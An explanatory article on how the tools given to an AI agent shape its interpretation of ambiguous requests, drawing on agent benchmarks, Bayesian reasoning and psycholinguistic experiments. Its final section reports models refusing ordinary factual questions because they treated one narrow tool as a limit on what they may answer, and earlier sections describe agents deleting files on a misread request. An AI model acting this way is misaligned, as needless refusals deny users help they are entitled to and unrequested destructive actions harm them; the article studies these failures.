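# How the tools an AI agent is given affect its reading of ambiguous requests

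## What a tool list tells an agent about a request

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools as well as write text. A tool is a program that does something the model cannot do alone, such as searching the web, sending an email or deleting a file. The developer of an application usually chooses the agent's toolset, which is all the tools whose definitions the agent can see when it handles a request. Users seldom see this list. They type requests in everyday language, and these are often ambiguous, meaning that they fit more than one goal or leave out something the agent needs to act. Each goal that an ambiguous request could express is a reading of it.

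An agent interprets a request using both its wording and the list of available tools. If the request stays the same but a change in the toolset leads the agent to act on a different reading, the toolset has steered it. Steering can help, because tools sometimes indicate what a person wants, but it can also lead an agent to do something nobody asked for. Developers often shorten the tool list to prevent mistakes, which might prevent misreadings or might only change their form. People face a version of the same problem, because they also interpret instructions in light of affordances, the actions that an object makes possible for a particular person.

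### How tools reach the model

A language model produces text and nothing else. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes the division of labour: the model writes out a call with suitable parameters, and the surrounding system, which holds the code and the passwords, executes it and may pass the result back. For this to work the model needs a tool definition, meaning the name, description and list of parameters that tell it what a tool does. Here is an invented one, in the format that Anthropic's *Define tools*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, lays down:

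```json
{
  "name": "delete_file",
  "description": "Permanently remove one file.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path": {"type": "string", "description": "Where the file is"}
    },
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

The definition doesn't include the code that removes the file. Unless the developer adds instructions elsewhere, the model has only these few words to work out what the tool is for.

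Tool definitions reach the model as part of its prompt. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the system inserts them into the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, in a syntax the model was trained on. Anthropic's system builds a special prompt from the definitions, the tool settings and any instructions the developer has written. This prompt begins with a statement that the model has tools for answering the user's question. Anthropic says it designed the prompt to instruct the model to use them, so supplying tools also encourages their use. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* lists the extra system prompt at 286 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) for Claude Opus 5.5, not counting the definitions, and the system omits this prompt when there are no tools.

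Tools also differ in how they got onto the list. A developer may write two or three for a single job. Others come in bulk through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that outside servers use to offer tools to an agent. Someone who connects a file server in order to search old reports may also get its delete tool.

### Four steps from request to action

To turn a request into a result, an agent has to settle on a reading, choose a tool, fill in the tool's parameters, and then act, answer in words or ask the user a question. This division is for analysis, and a model may not work through the steps separately or in that order.

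Suppose a user types "Clean up the report folder". An agent with delete tools might remove the old drafts. An agent with tools for moving and renaming might sort the files by year. An agent whose only tool formats text might open each report and fix its headings. All of these are reasonable readings of "clean up", and the user presumably had one of them in mind.

An agent can go wrong at any step while getting the others right. Anthropic gives an example of a missing parameter, in which a user asks "What's the weather?" but the weather tool requires a location. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus is much more likely to notice the gap and ask, while Claude Sonnet, a model from a smaller line, may guess a place such as New York. Both models understand that the user wants a forecast. *RealControlBench* (2026), a set of tests for controlling models and agents, isolates the last step by making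 agents choose whether to call a tool, ask for a missing argument, or abstain because no available tool can do the job. Irrelevance tests, which check whether a model declines to use a tool that cannot serve the request, also measure this step.

*GIST-CMTF* (Suresh Babu and Shukla, 2026) shows that an agent can choose its tools soundly and still fail often because it misread the request, which supports treating interpretation as a separate step. Suresh Babu and Shukla study requests such as "handle my dentist appointment", which could mean finding the appointment, summarising it, moving it or cancelling it. They distinguish ordinary wrong-tool selection, where the agent knows the goal but picks a bad tool for it, from wrong-goal execution, where every call is valid for the goal the agent inferred but the user wanted something else. Across 120 controlled tasks and seven models, a system that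 always pursued its top guess at the goal ended in wrong-goal execution 19.4% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a version that could ask for clarification. They deliberately included ambiguous and incomplete requests in the task set, so 19.4% is not an estimate of how often agents misread people in daily use.

A log of tool calls begins at the choice of tool, so it is limited evidence of how the agent read the request. Suppose the log for the report folder contains a call to delete_file on an old draft. The agent may have taken the request to mean deletion, or it may have taken it to mean reorganising, found a duplicate, and had no tool for moving it elsewhere. The log entry is the same in both cases. Any text the model writes before the call can help to distinguish them, and Anthropic notes that Claude often comments on what it is about to do. But a developer can force a tool call, and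 on Anthropic's system the model then writes no explanation before it, even if the developer has asked for one.

### When the toolset is evidence of intent

It would be a mistake to treat all steering as error. If somebody chose the tools with the user's purpose in view, an agent that ignored them would be throwing information away. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the condition:

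P(reading | request, tools) ∝ P(reading | request) × P(tools | reading)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The term on the left is the probability of a reading once the agent has taken both the request and the toolset into account. The first term on the right is its probability from the request alone. The last term is the probability that the agent would have this toolset if the user did mean that reading. (The rule in this form assumes that, given the reading, the exact wording of the request has no further connection with which tools are present.)

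The folder example is simpler without the formatting reading. From the words alone, deletion then has a probability of 0.4 and reorganising 0.6. The agent finds that it has delete tools. If a developer would supply this toolset with probability 0.8 for users who want deletion and 0.2 for users who want reorganising, deletion scores 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and reorganising scores 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Dividing each score by their total of 0.44 gives deletion a probability of about 0.73, so it is now the more likely reading.

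Now suppose the delete tools came by default, as part of a package that every user of the product receives. The agent is then equally likely to have them under either reading, so the probability of deletion stays at 0.4. The result depends on the ratio between these two likelihoods. If the agent is four times as likely to have the tools when the user wants deletion, the probability of deletion rises to about 0.73. With these starting figures, deletion becomes the more likely reading only when the ratio exceeds 1.5.

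An agent will often be unsure whether its tools were chosen deliberately or came as a default package. Suppose it considers the two equally likely, and a default package would contain these tools half the time regardless of what the user wants. For each reading of the request, the probability of the toolset is then the average of its probabilities in the two cases. The resulting probability that the user wants deletion falls between what it would be if the agent knew the tools were chosen deliberately and what it would be if it knew they were a default package.

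| Where the tools came from | P(tools) if deletion | P(tools) if reorganising | Probability of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for the task | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Equal chance of choice or default | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Default package | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Developers normally choose an agent's tools before a particular user has typed anything, so the choice cannot be a response to that user's wishes. The tools are still indirect evidence of intent, because the developer expected a certain kind of customer or the user picked the product knowing what it does. Someone who opens an application sold as a disk cleaner, for example, probably wants things deleted. An agent that has already included this in its starting probabilities should not adjust for it again on seeing the delete tools, because that would count the same evidence twice.

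The shift also affects whether the agent asks for clarification. Suresh Babu and Shukla give each candidate goal a confidence score, and in their simplest version the system asks if the top score is below a threshold or too close to the runner-up. With a threshold of 0.7 (another invented number) and a small required lead, the agent would ask about the folder request if it had only the words to go on, because the best reading, reorganising, scores 0.6. Once the tools raise deletion to 0.73, the agent deletes without asking, with a 27% chance of having misunderstood. If the tools were really supplied by default, it has skipped the question because of worthless evidence. Suresh Babu and Shukla also describe a risk-sensitive variant that requires more confidence before it makes tools for deleting, sending or sharing available, which is a sensible precaution here.

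### What an agent cannot do

An agent with only a text-formatting tool cannot delete files, but that doesn't show that the user didn't want files deleted. What the agent can do is easy to confuse with evidence of what the user meant, because both narrow down what the agent might do next.

Users sometimes ask for things their agents cannot do. For *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) had ten volunteers write 1,000 instructions for 100 real tools. Of the problematic instructions, 56.0% lacked necessary information and 15.3% asked for something the tools could not do. The volunteers made these impossible requests even though they could see the tool and were writing instructions meant to call it. The toolset was therefore far better evidence of their intent than it usually is. Ordinary users do not see the tool list, so they have less to guide what they ask for. Wang and colleagues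 warn that existing agents may respond to such requests by picking an available tool more or less at random, instead of telling the user that the request is beyond their tools.

*RealControlBench* separates the user's goal from the agent's ability to serve it by keeping the goal fixed while changing the available tools. When no available tool can satisfy a request, the correct response is to abstain. A scripted continuation then adds the missing tool, and the agent should call it.

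Some designs make it harder to separate what the tools can do from what the user wants. The system that Suresh Babu and Shukla built draws its candidate goals from the same vocabulary that describes what the tools require and produce. If nothing in that vocabulary covers deleting a file, deletion cannot be a candidate, however plainly the user's words suggest it. The system can still ask a question when its confidence is low. But it might also give a high score to the best goal it can represent, and so substitute what is feasible for what the user wants without anyone having decided that it should.

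Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, draw a parallel distinction about knowledge. The question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has one answer for the 1967 film and another for the 2016 film. Tang and colleagues call the full set of valid alternatives world ambiguity, and the alternatives that a given model knows and can answer model ambiguity. A model that knows only one of the films has only one interpretation to act on. The parallel with tools is imperfect, because an agent without a delete tool still knows what deleting a file is. It can therefore recognise that a request may mean deletion, tell the user that it cannot delete files, and ask whether something else would help.

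A missing tool can still count as evidence if it passes the same test as a tool that is present. If a developer left out a deletion tool because the product's users never want to delete anything, its absence makes deletion a less likely reading. If the developer left it out for safety, or never got around to adding it, its absence is about equally likely whatever the user wants, so it should hardly change the agent's reading.

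### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, explains that a system or developer message lists the available tools and that the assistant typically decides which of them, if any, suit the task. To work out intent, it directs the assistant to look past the literal wording to the underlying purpose and the context, including contextual cues, background knowledge and user history. A tool list could reasonably count as a contextual cue. As a starting point, the assistant should generally assume that users have the goals of an average, reasonable person, and it should avoid trivial questions. If intent remains unclear, it should give a robust answer or a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask as appropriate. The standard is stricter for agents, which should limit the expected irreversible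 harm from a misunderstanding.

To illustrate the risk of pursuing the wrong objective, OpenAI gives an example very similar to the report folder, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. In another example, the user asks the assistant to clean up their email by unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting old promotions. This request is hardly ambiguous, but the approved reply still offers to show a list first and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. Here the agent is cautious in the final step, when it decides whether to act or ask.

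The *Model Spec* also describes a case in which the product helps show what a request calls for. A user asks for a fix to a memory leak while ChatGPT is connected to their coding app and set to apply code automatically. The approved response changes the code directly, though an explanation might have been enough in a bare chat window. By the probability rule, this is sound if the user turned the setting on, since people who want only an explanation would have little reason to do so. The setting would be weaker evidence if it were on by default. Elsewhere, the document includes a list of allowed tools as part of an agreed scope of autonomy. Such a list records what the agent may do, and a user who permits it to delete things may not want anything deleted.

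OpenAI instructs the assistant in its *Model Spec* to say explicitly when it cannot fulfil an instruction. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record later updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026, the second of which added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Outsiders have more difficulty establishing how well the models follow these norms when they have tools, because the evaluation prompts that OpenAI has published for the *Model Spec* cover text-only interactions, and the company measures behaviour in agentic settings internally.

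Anthropic's developer documentation describes how Claude uses tools more than what it should infer from them. According to the documentation, Claude's default is to call a tool if the tool's description covers what the user has asked for and the conversation so far doesn't contain the answer. For facts that rarely change, creative work and ordinary chat, it replies without a tool. Developers can change this default with a sentence in the system prompt. A match between request and description is a reasonable basis for calling a tool, but it can't resolve an ambiguous request by itself. For example, "Clean up the report folder" fits a tool for removing old files as well as it fits one for sorting them.

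### What a clean test needs

To test whether a toolset steers an agent, a researcher has to keep the wording of the request fixed and vary the tools. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) gives a model the same question with and without a tool that the question does not require, and then again after the conversation already includes a use of that tool. Any difference between the first two runs must come from the tool's availability, apart from chance variation, which repeated runs can average out. Without the no-tool control, a researcher could not distinguish steering from a preference the model already had. However, the study concerns how models answer, and its questions are not ambiguous in the way the folder request is.

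When requests are ambiguous, the researcher must also know what each user intended. Otherwise the researcher can see that the agent's reading changed, but not whether it got worse. One way to know is to assign goals in advance, so that some users want deletion and others want reorganising, but all of them send the same sentence. If the agent deletes every time, the share of requests it misread is the share that came from users who wanted reorganising.

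On Anthropic's system, a no-tool control doesn't isolate the effect of a tool's definition, because adding the first tool also adds a general prompt that encourages tool use. A second control with an unrelated tool would hold that prompt constant. OpenAI's system lets a developer keep the whole tool list in the request but restrict calls to a subset of it, which OpenAI recommends for the savings from prompt caching. A researcher could use this setting to separate the effect of having a delete tool on the list from the effect of being able to call it.

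Even a well-controlled experiment leaves open whether the steering was a mistake. The experimenter assigns the toolset at random, so it carries no information about the user. But the agent hasn't been told this, and in a real application it might be right to treat the tools as a hint. The experimenter can resolve this by telling the agent where its tools came from. If the agent is told that every user gets the same package and it still moves towards deletion, the probability rule does not justify the shift.

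## How an instrument in the hand changes what people understand

Psychologists who study language ran tests of this kind on people long before AI agents existed. They kept a spoken instruction the same and changed what the listener could do with the objects on a table.

Their work draws on the idea of an affordance, a term coined by the American psychologist James Gibson, who set out the idea in *The Theory of Affordances* (1977). For Gibson, affordances are what the environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A flat surface at an adult's knee height affords sitting to an adult but not to a toddler, so the affordance depends on the person as well as the surface. It doesn't depend on what the person wants, since a chair affords sitting even to someone who would rather stand. Tools change affordances. With a hook, for example, a person can retrieve a ring from the bottom of a jar too narrow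 for their hand.

The experiments tested whether listeners use affordances to work out what a speaker means.

### A cube and two cans

A person who hears "the can" expects there to be exactly one can the speaker might mean. If two cans are on the table, the phrase is ambiguous unless something rules one out. Chambers, Tanenhaus and colleagues (2002), in *Circumscribing Referential Domains during Real-Time Language Comprehension*, tested whether physical size could rule out a can, and how quickly. Sixteen people followed instructions such as "Put the cube inside the can" while a head-mounted camera tracked their gaze. Each table held a large can and a small one, among other objects. The cube fitted inside both cans on half the trials and inside only the large one on the other half.

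The researchers timed the gap between the start of the word "can" and the last eye movement towards the can that the person went on to use. When the instruction used "the can", the gap averaged 542 milliseconds if the cube fitted both cans and 453 if it fitted only one. In filler trials, which are extra trials that hide the purpose of an experiment, the average was 412 milliseconds when the table held only one object of the kind named. The difference between 412 and 453 was not statistically reliable, so a second can that was too small for the cube seems to have distracted people little more than having no second can.

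Chambers and colleagues also tested whether these people were only solving a puzzle. Once they heard "Put the cube inside", they could have looked for any container that would work, without using its size to interpret the words that followed. On half the trials, the researchers said "a can" instead of "the can". "A can" sounds natural when either can will do and odd when only one will. If people were only looking for a workable container, they should have been faster with one workable can whichever article they heard. Instead, with "a can", they settled on a can sooner when both were large enough.

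This is good evidence that size affected how people interpreted the phrase, not only how they planned the movement. It is less conclusive about timing, because Chambers and colleagues could not completely rule out that listeners first considered both cans and then quickly used size to exclude one when they heard "the".

### How a hook produces a misreading

In the cube study, knowing what was possible helped people understand the instruction sooner. The same knowledge can also mislead them, as Chambers, Tanenhaus and Magnuson showed in *Actions and Affordances in Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution* (2004), using sentences that are only briefly ambiguous.

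The best-known sentence of this type is "Put the apple on the towel in the box". Up to the word "towel", it could be an order to put the apple on the towel. The last three words show that the apple is already on the towel and should go in the box. Spivey et al. (2002) found that the objects in view determined how people first understood "on the towel". With one apple on the table, listeners often glanced at an empty towel, as if the apple should go there. With two apples, they almost never did, because they needed "on the towel" to know which apple to pick up. A second experiment with recorded speech gave the same results, so the speaker's intonation was not the cause.

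Chambers, Tanenhaus and Magnuson varied how many of two possible objects a listener could act on. In their first experiment, 16 people heard eight critical instructions such as "Pour the egg in the bowl over the flour". Two eggs were always present. Sometimes both were liquid, and sometimes one was still solid, so that only the egg in the bowl could be poured. When both were liquid, listeners used "in the bowl" to choose between them. When only one was liquid, they seemed to ignore the solid egg and were more likely to look at an empty bowl, as if they had been told to pour the egg into it.

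This result has a weakness as evidence about affordances, because the verb "pour" already implies a liquid. Listeners might have ruled out the solid egg from the verb's meaning alone, without considering what they could do with the egg. The second experiment removed this problem by using "put", which applies to any solid object. Twenty-four people heard 12 critical instructions such as "Put the whistle on the folder in the box". The table held two whistles, one of them lying on a folder, and a second, empty folder. In one condition people used their bare hands and could move either whistle. In the other they held a hook that could lift only the whistle on the folder.

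The effect of the hook is easiest to follow one phrase at a time:

| Words heard | With bare hands | With the hook |
|---|---|---|
| "Put the whistle" | Either whistle is possible, so the listener needs to know which one | Only one whistle is possible, so the listener already knows which one |
| "on the folder" | This tells the listener which whistle to move | The listener no longer needs help choosing, and takes this as the place to put it |
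| "in the box" | This is the destination | This is the real destination, so the listener has to revise |

The misreading is in the middle row. "Put" requires a destination, and a listener who already knows which whistle is meant has no other obvious use for "on the folder". This reasoning explains the result, but people need not go through it consciously.

To detect the misreading, the researchers recorded how often people looked at the empty folder, where the whistle would go if "on the folder" were the destination. They compared the ambiguous instruction with an unambiguous one, "Put the whistle that's on the folder in the box". This controls for the possibility that a person holding a hook might look around the table more for reasons unrelated to the sentence. The hook increased looks to the empty folder when the instruction was ambiguous but had no comparable effect when it was clear.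 The test of whether the hook's effect depended on the ambiguity gave F(1,20) = 11.00. If it did not, a value that large would turn up in fewer than one experiment in 200.

The researchers also included filler trials that stopped people from predicting how they would use the instrument. If people given a hook always had to move the object it suited, they might have learned to choose the whistle before hearing the instruction.

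This fits the definition of steering used for agents, because a different instrument led to a different first interpretation while the words and objects stayed the same. That interpretation was also wrong, but people recovered within moments because the rest of the sentence named the box. The experiment shows that an instrument can cause a temporary misreading, but it gives no reason to expect that people with hooks will carry out the wrong instruction. The study was also small and used a narrow range of sentences.

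The cube and whistle experiments suggest that people consider what they can do while they are working out what a request means, not afterwards. Chambers and colleagues discuss a proposal by the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson that comprehension has three steps: identify the objects that the words refer to, establish what can be done with those objects, and combine these possibilities into a coherent action. Chambers and colleagues agree that all three matter but doubt that they are separate stages, because the third appears to affect the first.

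### What the speaker can do

The person asking also has abilities and limits, and these can be better evidence of what they mean. A cook who could easily reach the flour has little reason to ask someone else to move it. In *Pragmatic effects on reference resolution in a collaborative task*, Hanna and Tanenhaus (2004) had people help a cook follow a recipe. The cook worked with the researchers and followed a script. Some ingredients and utensils were in an area that both could reach, and others were in the helper's area, beyond the cook's reach.

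The cook sometimes asked for something that matched two objects, one in each area. A typical request was "Could you put the cake mix next to the mixing bowl?" when there were two packets of cake mix. If the cook's hands were empty, helpers considered only the packet on their own side. If the cook's hands were full, they considered the cook's packet as well. The helper's abilities and the objects were the same in both cases. The sensible explanation is that helpers expected a cook with free hands to pick up the nearer packet without asking, so they took the request to mean the other one.

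In a seminar presentation on the experiment, Faust (2014) gives details that affect how strong its evidence is. There were 12 helpers, and the cook wore sunglasses, presumably to hide where she was looking. The researchers had told the helpers beforehand to move things from their own area because the cook could not reach them, and to move things from the cook's area when she was busy. The helpers therefore did not have to work out the connection between full hands and nearby objects themselves. Faust also notes that the wording differed slightly between conditions. A cook with full hands began with "Oh, first could you", which may itself have been a clue. The experiment still shows that listeners can apply such a rule while hearing a request, but it is weaker evidence that they would come up with the rule unaided.

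Psychologists still disagree about how early listeners take a speaker's situation into account. In *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*, Barr et al. (2025) recount that the first eye-tracking studies suggested people start from their own point of view and use what they share with the speaker mainly to correct mistakes. Later studies detected effects of shared knowledge from the earliest moments. A more recent proposal is that listeners combine both perspectives and weight them according to the situation, but Barr et al. think this conflicts with findings that perspective has little or no effect on which words come to mind. The dispute is mostly about fractions of a second, and both sides can accept that listeners use a speaker's circumstances at some point before they act.

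### When a familiar use hides another

The hook made one action stand out because it was the only one possible. Objects can also make people overlook a possible action. The German psychologist Karl Duncker demonstrated this with what is now called the candle problem, described in *On Problem-Solving* (1945). He asked people to fix small candles to a door at eye level, using things on a table that included tacks, matches and small cardboard boxes. The solution is to tack the boxes to the door and stand the candles on them.

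In Duncker's candle problem, people had to realize that they could use boxes as shelves for candles. Some were given empty boxes, and others were given boxes that held the candles, tacks and matches. All seven people with empty boxes solved the problem, compared with three of the seven with full ones. The boxes worked equally well as shelves in both cases, but a box full of tacks looks like a container, and people who saw it that way were less likely to think of another use for it. Duncker called this functional fixedness.

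The result needed repeating because each group had only seven people. Robert Adamson repeated the experiment in *Functional Fixedness as Related to Problem Solving* (1952), with 57 people and a 20-minute limit. Twenty-four of the 28 people given empty boxes found the solution (86%), compared with 12 of the 29 given full boxes (41%).

People went wrong at different points in the candle and whistle experiments. Everyone in the candle experiments knew the goal, but the full boxes interfered with finding a way to reach it. In the whistle experiment the action was simple, and the hook affected what people took the words to mean. For an agent, the equivalent of functional fixedness would be understanding a request correctly but failing to notice that an available tool could serve it, because the tool's description mentions only some other use.

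People sometimes attribute both effects to the "law of the instrument". The philosopher Abraham Kaplan named it in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), with the example of a small boy who is given a hammer and finds that everything needs pounding. Two years later, the psychologist Abraham Maslow wrote the version about treating everything as a nail. Kaplan was writing about scientists, who tend to formulate their problems to suit the techniques they already know. His law is a shrewd observation about professional habits, but it isn't an experimental result, and it claims more than the hook study supports. In that study, holding a hook only led people to consider fewer whistles, and so to briefly misunderstand one phrase.

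### Are a few objects on a table enough?

The cube, apple, egg and whistle experiments used simple scenes and repetitive instructions, which may have encouraged a way of listening that people do not use elsewhere. Ferreira, Foucart and Engelhardt (2013) make this case in detail in *Language processing in the visual world*. Someone who has several seconds to study four objects can work out which will probably move and which will be destinations. After a few trials, they also know that every sentence will be an instruction to put one object somewhere. By the time the speaker begins, the listener may already have predicted the sentence and only be checking the words against that prediction.

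Ferreira and colleagues tested this with instructions such as "Put the book on the chair in the bucket". In their first experiment, 32 students saw four objects on a screen for three seconds before the instruction began. Further experiments removed the preview or added objects. Listeners made the usual misreading, glancing at the empty chair, only when they had a preview and the display was simple.

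The misreading is still real, but this limits where to expect it. Filler trials like those in the hook experiment keep people from predicting how they will use an instrument, but not from learning that each trial involves moving an object to a new place. Chambers, Tanenhaus and Magnuson tested a small set of objects, and Ferreira and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a hook would have the same effect on someone who walked into a crowded workshop and was immediately told what to do.

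Eye movements are also harder to interpret in crowded scenes. Ferreira and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people looked at photographs of cluttered places, such as a garage, while hearing a sentence that named four of the objects. Over 22 seconds, people had about an 85% chance of looking at the first or last object named, and about a 10% lower chance of looking at the two in between, though they presumably understood all four names. So if nobody glanced at the empty folder in a crowded scene, that would be poor evidence that nobody had misread the phrase.

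Defenders of the method have two replies. First, the contrast between "the can" and "a can" is hard to explain if people were only looking for something to do. This answers the charge of puzzle-solving better than it answers Ferreira and colleagues, because a listener who has studied the display in advance may still be sensitive to articles. Second, similar effects occur in richer settings. *All P's or mixed vegetables?*, a 2013 commentary, maintains that in more natural tasks, including conversation, listeners are remarkably quick to take account of possible actions and of what the speaker knows and intends, though it says it has no space to develop the argument. The cooking experiment, with about ten real objects and a partner to talk to, gives the claim some support. But it concerned which packet of cake mix the cook meant, and Ferreira and colleagues note that none of the studies with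 richer scenes had tested the kind of ambiguity in the apple and whistle sentences.

### What carries over to an agent that reads text

The logic of the hook experiment is the part most likely to apply to agents. If a listener excludes everything it cannot act on, a description meant to distinguish two objects seems unnecessary, and the listener interprets it another way. An agent could do the same with files. Suppose a user has two reports, a PDF on the desktop and a Word document in the archive folder, and types "Copy the report in the archive folder". Since there are two reports, the natural reading is that the user wants a copy of the one in the archive. But suppose the agent's only copying tool handles only PDFs. If the agent ignores the Word document because it can't copy it, "the report" must be the PDF, and "in the archive folder" becomes the place to put the copy. The agent then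 copies the wrong report into the archive, when it should have explained that it cannot copy Word documents.

In the experiments, the researchers wrote each sentence so that its ending, such as "in the box", would correct the listener, and the misreading lasted for less time than it takes to pick up a whistle. A user's message to an agent may end while it is still ambiguous. An agent that misreads it will act on the wrong interpretation unless it asks a question or finds the answer somewhere else. A bias that is brief and harmless in people could therefore do more damage in an agent, even if it were no stronger.

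The agent also has less justification for using its tools' limits to decide what a request refers to. The speaker in the hook experiment knew which instrument the listener was holding, so listeners could reasonably assume that "the whistle" meant the one they could lift. Users seldom see an agent's tools. Someone who types "the report" without knowing that the agent can copy only PDFs can't be relying on that limit to show which report they mean.

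The form of the request may also matter. An instruction normally presupposes that the action is possible, whereas a question such as "Can you put the cube inside the can?" leaves that open, so the listener has less reason to disregard the small can. Chambers and colleagues tested such questions in a preliminary experiment, and response times suggested that people did not at first use the cube's size to narrow the choice. The researchers couldn't compare the results directly with those for instructions because people often answered before moving their eyes. Users of AI agents often phrase instructions as questions. "Can you delete the old drafts?" could be a question or an instruction, and an agent that treats it as an instruction assumes that deletion is both possible and wanted.

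The experiments differ from an agent's situation in other ways. A person holding a hook has one instrument and can see which whistle it will lift. An agent may have dozens of tools and knows them only through their written definitions, which can be vague or wrong about what the tools will do. It can also reply in words, while people in these studies were there to move objects. The cook's helper could see whether the cook's hands were full, but an agent usually has little idea what its user could easily do without help.

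The findings about timing apply only partly to AI agents. On OpenAI's system, the tool definitions come before the conversation, so the model always has something like the preview that Ferreira and colleagues found necessary for the misreading. An agent with three or four tools therefore seems rather like a person studying a sparse table. But the comparison is based on the order of the text, and a language model does not spend those seconds looking from one object to another. Only experiments on models can establish whether they form expectations about a request from the tools they have already read.

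## General questions asked beside one narrow tool

Giving a language model a tool can change how it responds even to a clear question. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Saanvi Paturi and colleagues asked six models for simple facts, such as the capital of Australia, and the models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly. When the researchers added one tool that the questions did not require, accuracy fell to 63.5%. In many of the failures, the model declined to answer and never called the tool.

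### The same question with and without a tool

Paturi and colleagues wrote 500 pairs of questions, 50 in each of ten subjects, and gave each subject one tool. The first question in a pair needs the tool. The second is on the same subject, but the model should be able to answer it from memory. The calculus tool, for example, works out definite integrals, which are numbers such as the area under a curve between two points. In one pair, the first question is to find the integral of x² from 0 to 2, which is 8/3. The second is to find the indefinite integral of x², which is a formula, x³/3 + C, that the tool cannot produce. The weather tool looks up current conditions, and the general question might be which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather.

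Each model answered the general question without the tool, with it, and again after using it successfully on the paired tool question. In a fourth condition, the researchers gave the model the tool question and the tool, to check that it could still use the tool when necessary. They did not tell the models to use or avoid the tool.

The results for the general questions, in percent, varied enormously between models:

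| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool available | Called the tool when available | Correct after an earlier call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 | 65.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 | 94.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 | 99.2 |

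Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three Google models, got 383 of the 500 questions wrong when it had the weather tool. It called the tool in only 39 trials, so unneeded calls cannot explain at least 344 of those errors. When asked about an anemometer (an instrument that measures wind speed), it answered correctly without the tool, but with the tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information.

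Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, failed differently. It called the tool in 380 trials and got 310 questions wrong, so at least 190 of its wrong answers involved a tool call.

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes, in research on agents that search the web, how a model can abandon a correct answer from memory when a tool returns nothing useful, and instead report that it has too little information. Llama called the tool on every question that needed one but answered only 35% of them correctly, so some of its losses probably also reflect a more general difficulty with using tool results.

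Grok 4.1 Fast made unneeded calls in 16% of trials and still answered everything correctly, so an unneeded call doesn't always prevent a correct answer. A model's general ability also doesn't predict how many answers it loses. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the Gemini models, lost about a third of its answers, while GPT-OSS 20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, lost almost none.

These gaps are far too large to be chance, although Paturi and colleagues ran each question only once per condition and repeated some questions within four of the subjects. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the six models tested, judged all the answers, including its own and those of the two other Gemini models. Any favouritism towards those three would probably have made their fall look smaller than it was. A more serious limit is that each model had only one tool at a time, so the figures may not apply to an agent with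 a dozen.

### After an earlier tool call

The averages in the table don't show how many individual answers changed. The models got 2,945 general questions right without a tool, but they got 1,056 of those wrong once the tool was available. After an earlier, proper tool call, they got 410 of the 1,056 right again. They also got 232 questions wrong that they had answered correctly when the tool was available but not yet used.

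The improvement is convincing for two models. Llama regained 165 answers and lost 31, and Flash-Lite regained 99 and lost 21. Llama also made unneeded calls in 53% of trials, down from 76%. Flash-Lite made them about as often as before, so it seems mainly to have become more likely to answer.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, new losses outnumbered recoveries by 81 to 64, and for Pro by 86 to 74. If each change were equally likely to be a loss or a recovery, splits at least this uneven would occur about one time in five for Flash and more than one time in three for Pro. So there is little reason to think the earlier call made either model worse overall. Without repeated runs, it is also impossible to say how many answers would have changed if a model had simply been asked the same question twice.

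The earlier exchange gave the model examples of both a tool call and a helpful answer. A control conversation with an earlier answer but no tool call could separate their effects.

### Reading a tool's scope as a limit

Paturi and colleagues suggest that some models treat the scope of the tool as a limit on what they may answer. A model with a weather tool would then treat any question that isn't about the weather as out of scope.

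On this explanation, the model understands the question. "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" has one sensible reading, with or without an astronomy tool. The assistant's role is unclear, though, because a developer who attaches a single tool might be building a general assistant with one extra ability or a service that does one thing. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether models answer or refuse, and only indirect evidence about how agents interpret ambiguous requests.

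A lone tool is some evidence of a narrow role if developers usually attach one tool to single-purpose services and many to general assistants. But even a weather service should explain what an anemometer is when a user asks. Flash-Lite appears to have limited itself to the tool's function, which is much narrower than the tool's subject.

Developers had complained about similar refusals in older Gemini models. In a forum thread, *Google Gemini not provides response if tools are given*, a developer reported that Gemini 1.0 Pro could name the US president without tools, but when given a tool for multiplying two numbers, it replied that the available tools lacked the desired functionality. Another thread, *The Gemini Pro function calling and normal question response do not work*, describes the same refusal when the model had two tools for a shop.

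In a later report, *Need help understanding function calling mixed with prompts answered without functions*, William_Blackburn describes giving Gemini 2.0 Flash a single tool for calculating salaries and asking it for a paragraph about San Francisco. The model replied that it could only calculate an employee's monthly salary. But it described machine learning after a successful salary calculation, and in another session it defined a word once he told it to ignore the tools. Someone who replied to him tried the same model and saw it choose properly between text and tool. These reports are only anecdotes, but they show models explicitly claiming to be limited to what their tools do.

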